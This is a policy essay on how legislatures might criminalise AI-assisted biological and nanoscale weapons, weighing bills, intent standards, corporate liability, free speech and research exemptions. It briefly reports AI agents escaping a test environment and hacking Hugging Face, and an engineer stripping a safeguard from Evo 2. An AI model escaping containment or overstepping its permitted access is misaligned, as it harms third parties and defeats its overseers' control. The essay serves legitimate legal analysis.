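Such a rule would not need to mention AI. Suppose two people write the same attack plan, one with a chatbot and the other from library books. If only the first has committed a crime, the law has punished the choice of research method. Legislators usually avoid this, so a killer is guilty of murder whether he used a knife or a car.

An AI-specific crime would also have to define AI, and definitions that seem sensible can cover almost anything. The New York State Assembly's *advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025), a bill to license high-risk systems, defines an advanced system as software that "autonomously performs functions traditionally requiring human intelligence". Chess programs and spam filters do that. Lawyers in a weapons trial could spend days arguing about whether the defendant's software qualified, even though the answer would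 have nothing to do with how dangerous the defendant was.

Legislators sometimes single out a tool. In the UK, Labour MP Preet Kaur Gill's *Firearms (3D Printing) Bill* would make it an offence to possess a blueprint for printing a gun. A printer lets someone avoid the gun dealer, whose licence and records give the police a chance to intervene. AI might similarly let someone avoid recruiting an expert who could go to the police. But a gun blueprint has few innocent uses, while people use chatbots for almost everything. The blueprint is more like a file of weapons instructions, which is just as dangerous whether AI or a person wrote it.

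Some legislators might prefer to keep the existing crimes and add a heavier sentence for using AI. This could punish the less dangerous offender more, because a trained virologist may not need a chatbot and a beginner who relies on one will probably fail. Prosecutors can already use a chatbot conversation as evidence.

Naming AI makes more sense when the law applies to the companies that build it. A bill published by the New York State Senate defines a "catastrophic risk" partly as a foreseeable risk that a leading model will give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition covers only incidents that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It describes what developers should guard against, so it almost has to mention their product, and it does not create a crime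 for users.

### Deterrence, company conduct and symbolism

One more offence is unlikely to deter someone who is prepared to kill thousands of people, and perhaps to die. Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think deterrence by punishment is increasingly insufficient against biological threats. They would rather use better detection, medical preparation and recovery to convince attackers that an attack will fail.

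This is a good argument against expecting much deterrence, but a preparatory offence can still be used to stop someone it has failed to deter. Helpers and suppliers may also be easier to deter than the person leading the plot, because they often have less commitment to the cause and more to lose.

Supporters also hope that a specific crime would lead AI companies to report alarming conversations sooner, because employees would know that what they were reading might describe an offence. That seems plausible, though there is no direct evidence for it. In Anthropic's five published cases, the difficulty was that nobody could tell what the scientists intended, and a new statute would not have resolved that. The law would mainly encourage reporting where a user openly states an intent to kill, and companies already have the strongest reason to act in those cases.

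Companies may respond better to rules they have helped to write. The World Economic Forum's *Should we ban weapons that don't even exist yet?* (2016) compares the Chemical Weapons Convention with the Arms Trade Treaty. The chemical industry advised the Convention's negotiators on what was feasible and later helped to carry it out through self-regulation. The arms industry was less systematically involved in the Arms Trade Treaty, and fewer states accepted the result. The treaties differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. AI companies would also have an obvious interest in a crime for which only their users could be prosecuted.

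A more political objection is that a legislature can create a new crime without buying equipment or hiring inspectors, and its members can then say they have dealt with the problem. The time and attention might have gone to prevention instead. According to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, one of two bipartisan US bills takes this alternative approach by requiring the health department to prepare a strategy to address the misuse of AI, particularly for biological or chemical weapons.

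A legislature can do both. Britain already has terrorism offences, and its ministers have still considered checks on orders for custom-made DNA. But the objection is a good reason to question a proposed offence. Before voting for it, a legislator could ask its sponsors to describe one realistic case that would end differently because of it. They could point to the lone planner, but not to a person who already has the weapon.

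### Banning what does not exist

Governments have sometimes banned weapons before they were in wide use. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade nuclear weapons in orbit when no country had stationed any there, and a 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people before armies had fielded them widely. An early ban is easier to agree on because no army depends on the weapon and no manufacturer would lose sales.

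In *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, Sean Howard (2002) proposed an "Inner Space Treaty" against nanotechnology weapons on similar grounds. According to the Foresight Institute's short notice of the article, which has the same title, he modeled the treaty on the one for outer space and wanted the nanoscale to become a sanctuary in the same way.

These precedents are less helpful for criminal law. A treaty can restrain a government that might start a weapons programme in ten years, but a prosecutor needs a defendant who has already done something. If the finished weapon is impossible to make, a defendant can only have taken earlier steps, which usually have lawful uses. Banning those steps can also ban legitimate work. The fallback treaty in Howard's article, for example, would outlaw all nanoscale research and development. According to the Foresight Institute's notice, this would essentially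 halt scientific and technological progress. That is only a slight exaggeration, because modern computer chips and many medicines depend on such research.

A current American bill on superintelligence faces the same difficulty. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison and compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. To stop such AI before it exists, they would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits.

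Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, objects that this punishes people for what a system might do rather than for any harm. One of the traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. By their account, the bill would outlaw products that companies already use. The article also criticises the bill for covering reckless as well as deliberate violations. Someone who thinks superintelligence could end humanity may accept all this in order to stop its development in time, and would think it absurd to wait for proof of harm.

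A crime aimed at models that could help someone make a biological weapon would face the same objection. Anthropic and OpenAI already take precautions with some of their models because they could not rule out that the models might give dangerous help. If that uncertainty were enough for a conviction, the law would punish the companies for their caution, and a company that tested less carefully might escape conviction. An offence that requires a person to intend harm avoids this problem because it would not apply to the model or its ordinary users.

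For nanoscale weapons, that leaves little reason for a separate crime now, as opposed to a wider definition based on purpose and harmful effect.

### Proposals that pair the two weapons

As of early December 2026, no public bill, draft treaty or model law appears to explicitly make it a crime to use AI for both biological and nanoscale weapons, though the number of AI bills makes it hard to be certain. People have still discussed the two dangers together for decades, mainly in writing on arms control.

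Howard begins his article with a warning from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, about the "terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". In 2000, Joy called for people to give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and AI, as the peace movement had asked nations to give up weapons of mass destruction. He grouped the three fields because each might put enormous power into the hands of a few people. But he wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge, which goes much further than punishing those who misuse it.

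Later writers mostly treated nanotechnology as a way to make biological weapons worse. Altmann included new chemical and biological weapons among the possible military uses of nanotechnology. Article 36 listed new biological agents that might copy themselves, and worried that better delivery methods could make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons more practical to use. Existing bans cover such weapons, so these concerns do not call for a crime that names both biological and nanoscale weapons.

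Recent bills tend to name only biological weapons or neither kind. The New York licensing bill would make it a felony for a company's staff to knowingly operate certain prohibited systems. The prohibited systems include autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, but not biological or nanoscale weapons. The New York bill on catastrophic risk names biological weapons but not nanoscale ones. The Arizona Legislature's *biologic weapons prohibition; crime* concerns biological weapons, as its title suggests. The summary of the Sanders and Casar bill mentions neither kind.

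In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has drafted a bill against superintelligence with the help of Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the bill aims to prohibit the development of superintelligence, restrict its precursors and start work on an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced it as a private member's bill, but such bills very rarely become law, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

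Joy's grouping made more sense in 2000, when AI help with either kind of weapon was speculation. Since then, researchers have measured some uplift in biology and none in nanoscale weapons. A statute that listed the two together might lead a court or the public to think the dangers were equally close.

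## Drafting the offence: conduct, intent, defendants and penalties

A legislator who wants to close the legal gap around the lone planner has to decide what conduct and intent make that person guilty, who else could be guilty, and how long the sentence should be. No recent bill settles these questions for AI help with biological weapons, but several bills and laws on AI or biology contain wording that a drafter could copy or should avoid.

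### A longer sentence for using AI

The simplest option is to keep existing crimes and add prison time when the offender used AI. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4667* (2025) would do this for every crime. Anyone who "develops, deploys, or modifies" an AI system and uses it to commit or attempt another crime would get eight years on top of the sentence for that crime, with no parole or probation.

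Eight more years make little difference to someone who already faces life in prison for making a biological weapon, but a great deal of difference to a minor offender. The bill adds them whether a person sets up a chatbot to write false insurance claims or to plan a massacre. The bill's wording may also exclude the most likely offender, because someone who types questions into ChatGPT is using an AI system but has arguably not developed, deployed or modified one.

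The bill's definition of AI is also a problem because it names chatbots but partly excludes "generative software that cannot act independently of a user". A defence lawyer could argue that an ordinary chatbot falls within the exclusion because it answers only when someone asks it something.

MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4667* (2025) lists no action after the bill went to the House Judiciary Committee in June 2025. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, predicts in *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy handed and punitive regulatory approach* that this bill and a companion bill on safety audits would drive AI developers out of the state. That criticism fits the audit bill better, since an honest developer has little to fear from a crime that requires criminal intent.

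### Using AI to prepare a weapon

A legislature could instead make it a crime to use AI to prepare a biological attack, even if the person never gets as far as an attempt. This would directly cover a person planning alone.

The Michigan bill has a general version of this offence, with a sentence of eight years for a person who merely "possesses" an AI system with the intent to use it to commit a crime. Almost everyone with a phone has access to a chatbot, so intent would be nearly the only thing left to prove. It is also unclear whether a person possesses a chatbot that runs on a company's computers. A person who downloads an open-weight model clearly does possess it, so the same plan might be a crime only if the person had downloaded the model.

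A better version would require an act that gives some sign of the intention, such as obtaining a detailed plan or buying equipment for it. An offence that requires both the act and the intention does not need to mention AI. The drafter could then start from Britain's offence of preparing for terrorism and remove the requirement of a political or similar motive.

### Making or supplying a purpose-built tool

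Britain has criminalised the tool itself in another field. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt "a thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years. Legislators had AI image generators in mind, but the offence does not mention AI, so courts will not have to decide whether the software counts as AI. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so it covers a file of model weights and a paid website.

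The offence also distinguishes between a general model and an altered one. Someone who trains an open-weight image model on abuse images has adapted it to make such images, but on a natural reading, the company that published the original model for ordinary pictures has not.

Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives 29 June 2026 as the date the Act takes effect. That date is right for some of the Act's offences, including a neighbouring one on tools that make fake intimate images of real people. In July, however, the official text still showed no starting date for the offence discussed here.

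Under that neighbouring offence, a person is guilty if "a reasonable person" would consider that they made or supplied the tool for this use, so a seller can't avoid liability by calling it a toy. A defendant who took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent has a defence. Possessing the tool is not a crime. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the minister Sarah Jones argued against adding a possession offence, saying that the supply offence and new rules for chatbots would together effectively ban the tool.

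This approach is harder to apply to biology. Child abuse images have no lawful use for the public, so a tool made to produce them has none either. A tool that predicts how a virus will change may be made for vaccine research and still help someone build a weapon. If the offence covered any tool that "facilitates" weapon-making, it would cover many of the tools used in modern biology.

The wording could determine whether the offence covers the engineer who weakened a safeguard in Evo 2 over a weekend to find out whether it was possible. An offence of adapting a tool so that it *could* help someone make a weapon might apply to that work, but an offence of adapting it *intending* that someone use it to make a weapon would not.

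A tool offence might also have few defendants. The scientists in Anthropic's five published cases used a general chatbot, not software built for weapons.

### Developing a system with the capability

The broadest option is to punish the development of a dangerous model, whatever anyone later does with it. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced, is mainly about AI that could overpower the army, the government, the intelligence services and the police. But it also punishes work designed to produce "a material improvement" in certain skills it treats as steps toward such a system. One is the ability to independently design, produce, modify or procure dangerous technologies, including biological weapons.

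Under the bill, an AI system acts "independently" only if people play no more than a nominal part, act at the system's direction, or otherwise lack meaningful control. An agent that ran a weapons project would meet this test, but a chatbot that advised a person who made the decisions would not. The uplift trials studied people using AI as an assistant, so the bill leaves out most of the help for which there is evidence.

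The American bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar covers more kinds of conduct. According to Reason, its ban on systems with "precursor" traits would cover possessing and funding them as well as developing or deploying them, even for use inside a company. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new federal department had staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department.

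A limit on computing is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to biological danger. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the amount of data. The largest version of Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters and learned from about nine trillion base pairs:

6 × 40 billion × 9 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

That is less than a quarter of the limit. The pause would therefore not cover one of the best-known biological design tools, but it would stop work on a large general model that had learned no virology.

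A capability crime can apply before anyone misuses a model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is public, so a law that applies only after misuse comes too late to stop the release. But a capability crime also gives developers a reason not to test their models.

### The mental element

Lawyers usually distinguish several states of mind. A person acts with purpose if they want the result, and with knowledge if they are aware of the relevant facts or practically certain of the result. A reckless person sees a serious risk and unreasonably takes it. Strict liability requires no guilty state of mind.

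Suppose the offence is contributing to someone's plan for a biological attack. The table shows who would be guilty if the law required at least the state of mind at the top of each column.

| Person who contributes to the plan | Purpose | Knowledge | Recklessness | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner, using a chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A seller who learns what the buyer intends and sells anyway | Usually no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
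| A developer who ignores testers' serious warnings | No | Usually no | Probably | Yes |
| A careful developer whose safeguards fail | No | No | No | Yes |

Requiring purpose protects researchers best, but it would not cover a seller who knows that a buyer plans an attack and doesn't care. Requiring only knowledge would cover that seller. A recklessness standard would also cover careless developers, but juries would have to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk when the harm is enormous and very unlikely. Suppose a developer believes there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will lead to an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, but the attack will almost certainly not happen, so jurors could reasonably disagree about whether releasing the model was reckless.

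ControlAI's bill is meant to make recklessness easier to prove. If a developer's work is materially connected with an improvement in one of the listed skills, the court presumes a substantial risk. The prosecutor must still show that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have acted differently. A developer charged with intentional development cannot argue in defence that they meant to produce benefits or that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". A team designing vaccines might improve a listed skill through the same work that produces the benefit.

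The British image-generator offence instead puts the burden of proof on the defendant. A person who supplies such a tool must prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. If the jury thinks innocence and guilt are equally likely, the defence fails. This is easier to accept when the tool has no lawful purpose and the maximum sentence is five years than when the defendant is a biologist facing decades in prison.

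Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed an offence closer to strict liability for chatbots. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the March 2026 debate, her amendment would have made it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces certain content, including tactics for terrorism and anything that "threatens national security" or encourages activity that threatens public safety. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison. The amendment did not require intention or knowledge, though English courts often presume that Parliament meant to require a guilty mind.

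Even a very reliable chatbot would fail such a test. If it gave a billion answers a day and one in 100 million contained forbidden content, it would produce that content ten times a day. The amendment also made it an offence to supply a chatbot without a risk assessment, or to find a risk and do nothing to manage it. These offences are more useful models because they concern what the company did, and a company could not avoid the duty to manage risks by refusing to look for them.

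The Lords approved a set of chatbot amendments in March, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), a law firm's summary. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, which regulates internet services. Kidron argued in March that enforcement under that Act had so far led to one fine, of £55,000. In the final Lords debate, the government's spokesman, Lord Hanson, said the disagreement was about what would be most effective and enforceable in practice. On 16 April the Lords voted 121 to 115 not to insist on the amendments, as UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records.

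### The user, the supplier and the developer

Criminal liability is easiest to justify for the user, who has the harmful intention, and next easiest for a supplier who knows of that intention. Under the Michigan bill, someone who distributes an AI system intending that another person use it for a crime would get four years, half the user's sentence. But a person who knowingly supplies many attackers may deserve a longer sentence than a user.

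Websites that host other people's files need separate treatment. Under the British image-generator offence, a service that stores a user's file is not guilty if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. A similar rule would suit sites that host thousands of open-weight models.

The developer of a general-purpose model is the hardest case, because its staff rarely know what a particular user intends. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new corporate offence for such cases. The immediate reason was an incident in July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A person who did this would have committed several crimes, but Slabe argues that no existing offence clearly applies to the company.

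Slabe borrows the structure of Britain's 2023 offence of failing to prevent fraud. A prosecutor would have to prove two things:

- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a level set in the statute;
- the defendant developed the system and deployed it, whether publicly or only within the company.

The company would then be guilty unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions to prevent such harm. Slabe calls this, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed.

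Another scholar, Mihailis Diamantis, would treat the AI like an employee and attribute its conduct to the company. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on how good its safeguards were. Slabe also rejects strict criminal liability, because convicting a company that had done everything right would make a conviction mean less and might deter useful work.

The advantage of a reasonable-precautions defence is that a company can use its careful testing and records to defend itself, whereas prosecutors could use the same records to convict it of a capability crime.

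But the proposal suits an AI agent that hacks systems better than a chatbot that gives advice on weapons. After a biological attack, the company would argue that the attacker caused the deaths and the chatbot only gave information. Slabe refers elsewhere to harm to which the system "materially contributed", and a statute covering chatbots would need those words in the offence itself. The offence also requires harm, so it would not apply if the police found the plan in time. A drafter could instead require proof that the model had materially helped someone prepare an attack.

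Slabe counts public release as deployment, so the original developer of an open-weight model might be liable for copies that strangers had altered. If users can remove every safeguard, the only reasonable precaution against some dangers may be not to publish the weights. A legislature might want that result, but it should decide so openly rather than leave it to a jury. A company that alters and runs somebody else's model might escape liability unless "developed" includes adapting.

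### Company officers

Directors may fear prison more than a fine on their company, so many statutes punish directors as well as the company. These statutes differ in how much a director must have done to be liable.

Under the British image-generator offence, a director or manager is guilty only if the company's crime happened with their "consent or connivance", meaning that they agreed to it or knowingly ignored it. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 also covers officers whose neglect contributed to the crime.

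ControlAI's bill goes further still, covering anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence and anyone who takes part in the activities behind it. To avoid liability, an individual must show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior programmer who knew nothing but had asked no questions might fail the last test. The court would consider the programmer's lack of authority only at sentencing.

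Slabe points to two American cases, *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior officers without requiring proof that they knew about the offence. An officer could avoid conviction by showing that they had been powerless to prevent it. But these were food and drug cases with light penalties. Park, who ran a supermarket chain with a rodent-infested warehouse, was fined $250. For a crime with a long prison sentence, requiring consent or connivance is safer.

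### Penalties

The texts differ more in their penalties than in almost anything else.

| Text | Required state of mind | Penalty for individuals | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4667 | Intent; for use in a crime, that crime's own mental element | Fixed 8 years; 4 years for suppliers | In committee |
| British image-generator offence | Tool made for the purpose; suppliers must disprove knowledge and suspicion | Up to 5 years | Enacted; not in force in July 2026 |
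| Kidron's chatbot amendment | None stated | Up to 5 years | Dropped in April 2026 |
| ControlAI's bill | Intent or reckless disregard | Up to life | Private member's bill |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Recklessness is enough | Up to 20 years | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Slabe's proposal | Company must prove reasonable precautions | None specified | Published proposal |

ControlAI's bill sets a maximum fine for companies of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The percentage applies above £180 million in turnover, so a company with £20 billion could be fined up to £2 billion. A court would also have to order that the model's weights be forfeited and, unless investigators needed them, destroyed. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving the company.

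The penalties part of ControlAI's bill also contains a cross-referencing mistake. Section 13(9) makes it an offence to ignore required precautions, but the bill attaches the punishment to section 13(7), which deals with a minister's duty to review an assessment. Such mistakes can matter. In 2018 an American judge dismissed a biological weapons charge because of an outdated cross-reference.

Senator Tom Cotton has proposed minimum sentences for a crime that does not involve AI. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Smuggling Deterrence Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4729, would require at least 20 years for smuggling a biological agent or toxin into the country, or for attempting or conspiring to do so. It would require at least five years for false statements about such material, including on a permit application. *Cotton Introduces Bill to Crack Down on Biological Smuggling*, from the senator's office,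 presents the bill as a response to charges against two government researchers. AIP's *Biosecurity Smuggling Deterrence Act of 2026* (2026) gives 10 June as the date of introduction and lists no co-sponsors.

The maximum sentence for smuggling is now 20 years, and the bill would make that the minimum. The bill does not require a hostile purpose, and the legal definition of a biological agent includes organisms that harm only plants. A scientist who deliberately smuggled in an undeclared crop disease for ordinary research would therefore get at least 20 years. A person who made a biological weapon could get less, because that crime has a maximum of life but no minimum. A scientist who regretted breaking the rules would also have a strong reason to stay silent. ControlAI's bill handles this problem better because it would require the government to set up a scheme to protect people who took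 precautions and report accidental results.

The maximum sentence for a preparatory offence should be lower than for making the weapon. If both carry the same sentence, someone who has already written a plan has less to gain by stopping. Britain allows life imprisonment for preparing terrorism and leaves judges to distinguish the cases, which works only if they use the lower part of the sentencing range.

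### Free-speech limits in the United States

In the United States, an offence that punishes words must comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may punish people for advocating violence only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and their words are likely to do so. A technical manual would rarely meet that test, because a reader might act on it months later or never.

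But instructions are different from advocacy. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed closely. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the First Amendment did not bar the lawsuit, because speech that helps someone commit a crime can lose its protection even if the crime is not imminent. The case later settled.

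*Rice* is a limited precedent for a new crime because it was a civil case and the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help murderers. Few publishers and almost no AI companies would concede that. The same court's 2025 decision on teaching people to make bombs extends the reasoning to a criminal conviction, but the teacher in that case knew what a particular student intended. Both decisions support an offence based on purpose or specific knowledge, but they give little support to punishing someone who publishes a paper or a model while aware that an unknown reader might misuse it.

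Legislators who wanted such a recklessness offence would probably have to show that it served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. Preventing an epidemic is a compelling interest, but it would be harder to show that the law spared textbooks, journalism and ordinary research.

Courts have not settled how far AI itself counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but model weights are billions of numbers that no person can read as an argument. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. If courts decide that publishing weights is speech, a ban on open-weight models will be harder to defend than a crime of misusing them.

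Prosecutors may use a defendant's own words as evidence of intent, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), but private writing can also be fantasy. A jury convicted a New York police officer of conspiracy to kidnap after he had talked online about abducting and eating women. The trial judge set the verdict aside, and in *United States v. Valle* (2015) an appeals court upheld the acquittal because the evidence was as consistent with fantasy as with a real plan. A person who describes an epidemic to a chatbot could raise the same defence.

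### A sample clause

The following clause does not mention AI, but it closes the gap in the law for a person who plans alone. It would add to the existing crimes of making and possessing biological weapons.

> (1) A person commits an offence if, intending that anyone use a biological weapon to kill or seriously injure people, the person makes, obtains or supplies a detailed plan, a material or a tool for making, acquiring or using the weapon. (2) A person also commits the offence by supplying such a plan, material or tool to someone the person knows has that intention. (3) It does not matter whether anyone used a computer, or whether the plan, material or tool would have worked. (4) The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison.

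| Words | Effect |
|---|---|
| "A person" | Includes a company, but not a chatbot |
| "intending" | Requires purpose, so a researcher who only fears misuse is not guilty |
| "anyone" | Covers people who plan to attack and people who want someone else to |
| "biological weapon" | Takes its meaning from existing law; a legislature could add devices that act in the body like a poison or disease |
| "to kill or seriously injure people" | Needs no political motive, so it includes a private grudge |
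| "makes, obtains or supplies" | Requires an act as well as a thought |
| "detailed plan" | Leaves out general questions and vague threats |
| "a material or a tool" | Covers ordinary supplies, but only with the intention |
| "for making, acquiring or using the weapon" | Connects the item to the attack |
| "knows" | Covers a supplier who has learned of the buyer's plan, but not one who only might have guessed |
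| "whether anyone used a computer" | Treats a chatbot and a library book alike |
| "would have worked" | Stops a planner from escaping because the AI made mistakes, as it did in every plan from Anthropic's protocol trial |
| "15 years" | Leaves room for a heavier sentence if the person makes the weapon |

The weakest word is "detailed". A jury would need experts to explain how much detail matters, and a defendant could complain of not knowing in advance how much was illegal. A list of required details would be clearer, but it would show people planning an attack what to leave out and might itself help them.

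Subsection (1) also allows a conviction for a plan that never left the defendant's computer. In the United States, this is open to constitutional challenge because the only act may be private writing. Requiring a purchase or another physical step would make the law less vulnerable to that challenge, but would restore much of the delay that the clause is meant to remove. As a compromise, a legislature could require evidence of intent from outside the conversation, such as a search for a target or a message to another person.

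The general law on attempts could make the clause cover more conduct than its drafters wanted. If a chatbot refuses to provide a plan, the user may still have attempted to obtain one. If prosecutors prove intent, a single question could therefore be a crime. The statute should specify whether attempts count, and the safer choice is to exclude them.

The clause also covers someone who plans to poison one relative with a toxin, although the case for a special offence rests on diseases that spread. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply the American chemical weapons law to a woman who had put irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and car, because Congress had not clearly indicated that the law should reach local crimes. Replacing "people" with "a large number of people" would exclude such cases, though prosecutors would then have to prove the intended scale.

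The clause does not cover attacks on crops or livestock. Nor does it cover a developer who recklessly releases a dangerous model without knowing of any particular attacker. Adding recklessness to subsection (2) would cover that developer, but also the university that publishes a useful biological model and the scientist who shares a method with a stranger.

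## Protecting legitimate research

An offence that requires proof of intent to harm excludes most scientists. But nobody can observe intent directly, and a vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory. Governments have tried to distinguish the two by purpose, licence and institutional approval, but each method leaves some honest researchers unprotected. Prosecutors have also charged researchers under shipping and fraud laws, to which a research exemption in a weapons statute does not apply.

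### Why the work looks alike

A company that makes a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this as one reason its filters block honest users. Another example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anyone who saw only the middle of either project would see people producing something dangerous.

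Other protective work has the same problem. Scientists who develop a diagnostic test need samples of whatever the test is meant to detect. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities have to ask dangerous questions, and if a model fails the test, they then possess the dangerous information it provided.

Anthropic warns that sophisticated users disguise harmful tasks as ordinary research, so a law can't exempt work just because someone calls it research. Investigators look for other signs of good faith, such as a funder, earlier publications, colleagues and a safety committee. University scientists usually have all of these, but an independent researcher may have none.

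| Way of protecting research | Who has to prove what | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty test of purpose, type and quantity | Governments justify their programmes to each other | Individuals, who cannot use the treaty as a defence |
| American wording on peaceful purposes | The prosecutor must prove that the purpose was not peaceful | Nobody in principle; in practice, people with few records |
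| Licence | The researcher must obtain it in advance | Many independent researchers and some foreign nationals |
| Institutional approval | The researcher and institution must show that the project is acceptable | People without an institution, many companies, some foreign partners |
| Safe harbour for AI testers | The tester must show that they met its conditions | Testers whom the company or government has not accepted |

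### Exempting a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention allows agents of types and in quantities justified for "prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". These limits make a false excuse harder to maintain, because a government that needs a few grams of an agent for vaccine research cannot use that research to justify a tonne.

The American weapons statute does not cover similar purposes or "bona fide" (genuine) research. For the offence that carries a life sentence, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had some other purpose. The ten-year possession offence depends more on whether the circumstances justify what the defendant possessed. The prosecutor still has to prove the case, but a jury will probably believe a professor's explanation for a freezer of samples more readily than a hobbyist's. Under either offence, researchers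 do not need an employer, a degree or American nationality for the exclusion to apply.

A state law modelled on the federal crime may omit the federal exemptions for protective and peaceful uses. The New York Civil Liberties Union's *Legislative Memo* opposed two state bills on bioterrorism, partly because the governor's version left those exemptions out. How much the omission matters depends on the mental element of the crime. A microbiologist is fairly safe without an exemption if the bill punishes only people who intend to kill, but the exemption may be the scientist's only defence if it punishes knowing possession.

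The Assembly's version included the exemptions, but the NYCLU still thought it far too broad. One of its examples was an animal rights activist who might face life in prison without parole for throwing bleach-laced paint at someone wearing fur. A research exemption wouldn't protect that activist. The NYCLU wanted the bill to require a terrorist aim and to let judges choose the sentence.

Arizona's HB 2974, which three state representatives introduced in 2026, would add all "modified messenger ribonucleic acid injections or products" to the state's definition of a weapon of mass destruction. The definition already covers devices that someone designed, or intends to use, to cause multiple deaths or serious injuries by releasing a biological agent. The bill would not require such design or intent for mRNA products, so a pharmacy's mRNA COVID-19 vaccines would count as weapons of mass destruction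 even if the pharmacist intended no harm.

It would be a serious felony to knowingly make, acquire, possess or supply these products, with no exception for research or medicine. The new offence would also cover every human gene therapy for an infectious disease, as well as nanoparticles that "alter genes" and create "a biosynthetic cell replication", a phrase the bill does not define. Some nanoscale products would therefore be in the same legal category as biological weapons, even if nobody had a hostile purpose.

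Prosecutors can often limit the harm from a badly drafted law by not enforcing it. HB 2974 would discourage this, because an official who knowingly failed to enforce the ban after receiving reasonable evidence would also commit an offence, and residents could sue. The bill's stated aim is to prohibit the products, so its sponsors would not see any of this as a drafting mistake. But legislators who want to stop weapons can avoid the same result by keeping hostile purpose in the definition of a weapon.

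### Licences

Licensing lets researchers know in advance what they are legally allowed to do. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* describes how Congress ordered the first American list of select agents in 1996 and restricted access to them after the anthrax letters of 2001. A registered laboratory does not have to persuade a jury that it had a good reason to hold a listed organism, and having a good reason is no defence to the possession charge for an unregistered one.

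Independent researchers may struggle to afford the security that registration requires. Some foreign scientists cannot qualify, whatever their research or personal history, because American law bars nationals of countries that the government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents.

A licence is also a poor defence to a weapons charge because, as the anthrax letters suggest, a person with lawful access to an organism can still plan to misuse it. It is better to treat breaches of Botswana's licensing law and the American select-agent rules as separate offences than to use compliance with them to decide who is innocent of a weapons charge.

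### The White House policy of July 2026

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) relies mainly on institutional approval. It is a condition of federal funding and creates no new crime. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which means work that gives a biological agent a more dangerous property, or has a substantial risk of doing so, and could seriously harm society. Work that only might have such a result can still receive money, after several steps:

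1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project could meet the definition.
2. If it could, a committee of at least five life scientists at the institution helps to assess its risks and benefits and writes a plan to reduce the risks.
3. A national review body, independent of the project, makes a recommendation to the funding agency, within 90 days where practicable.
4. If the work later appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours.

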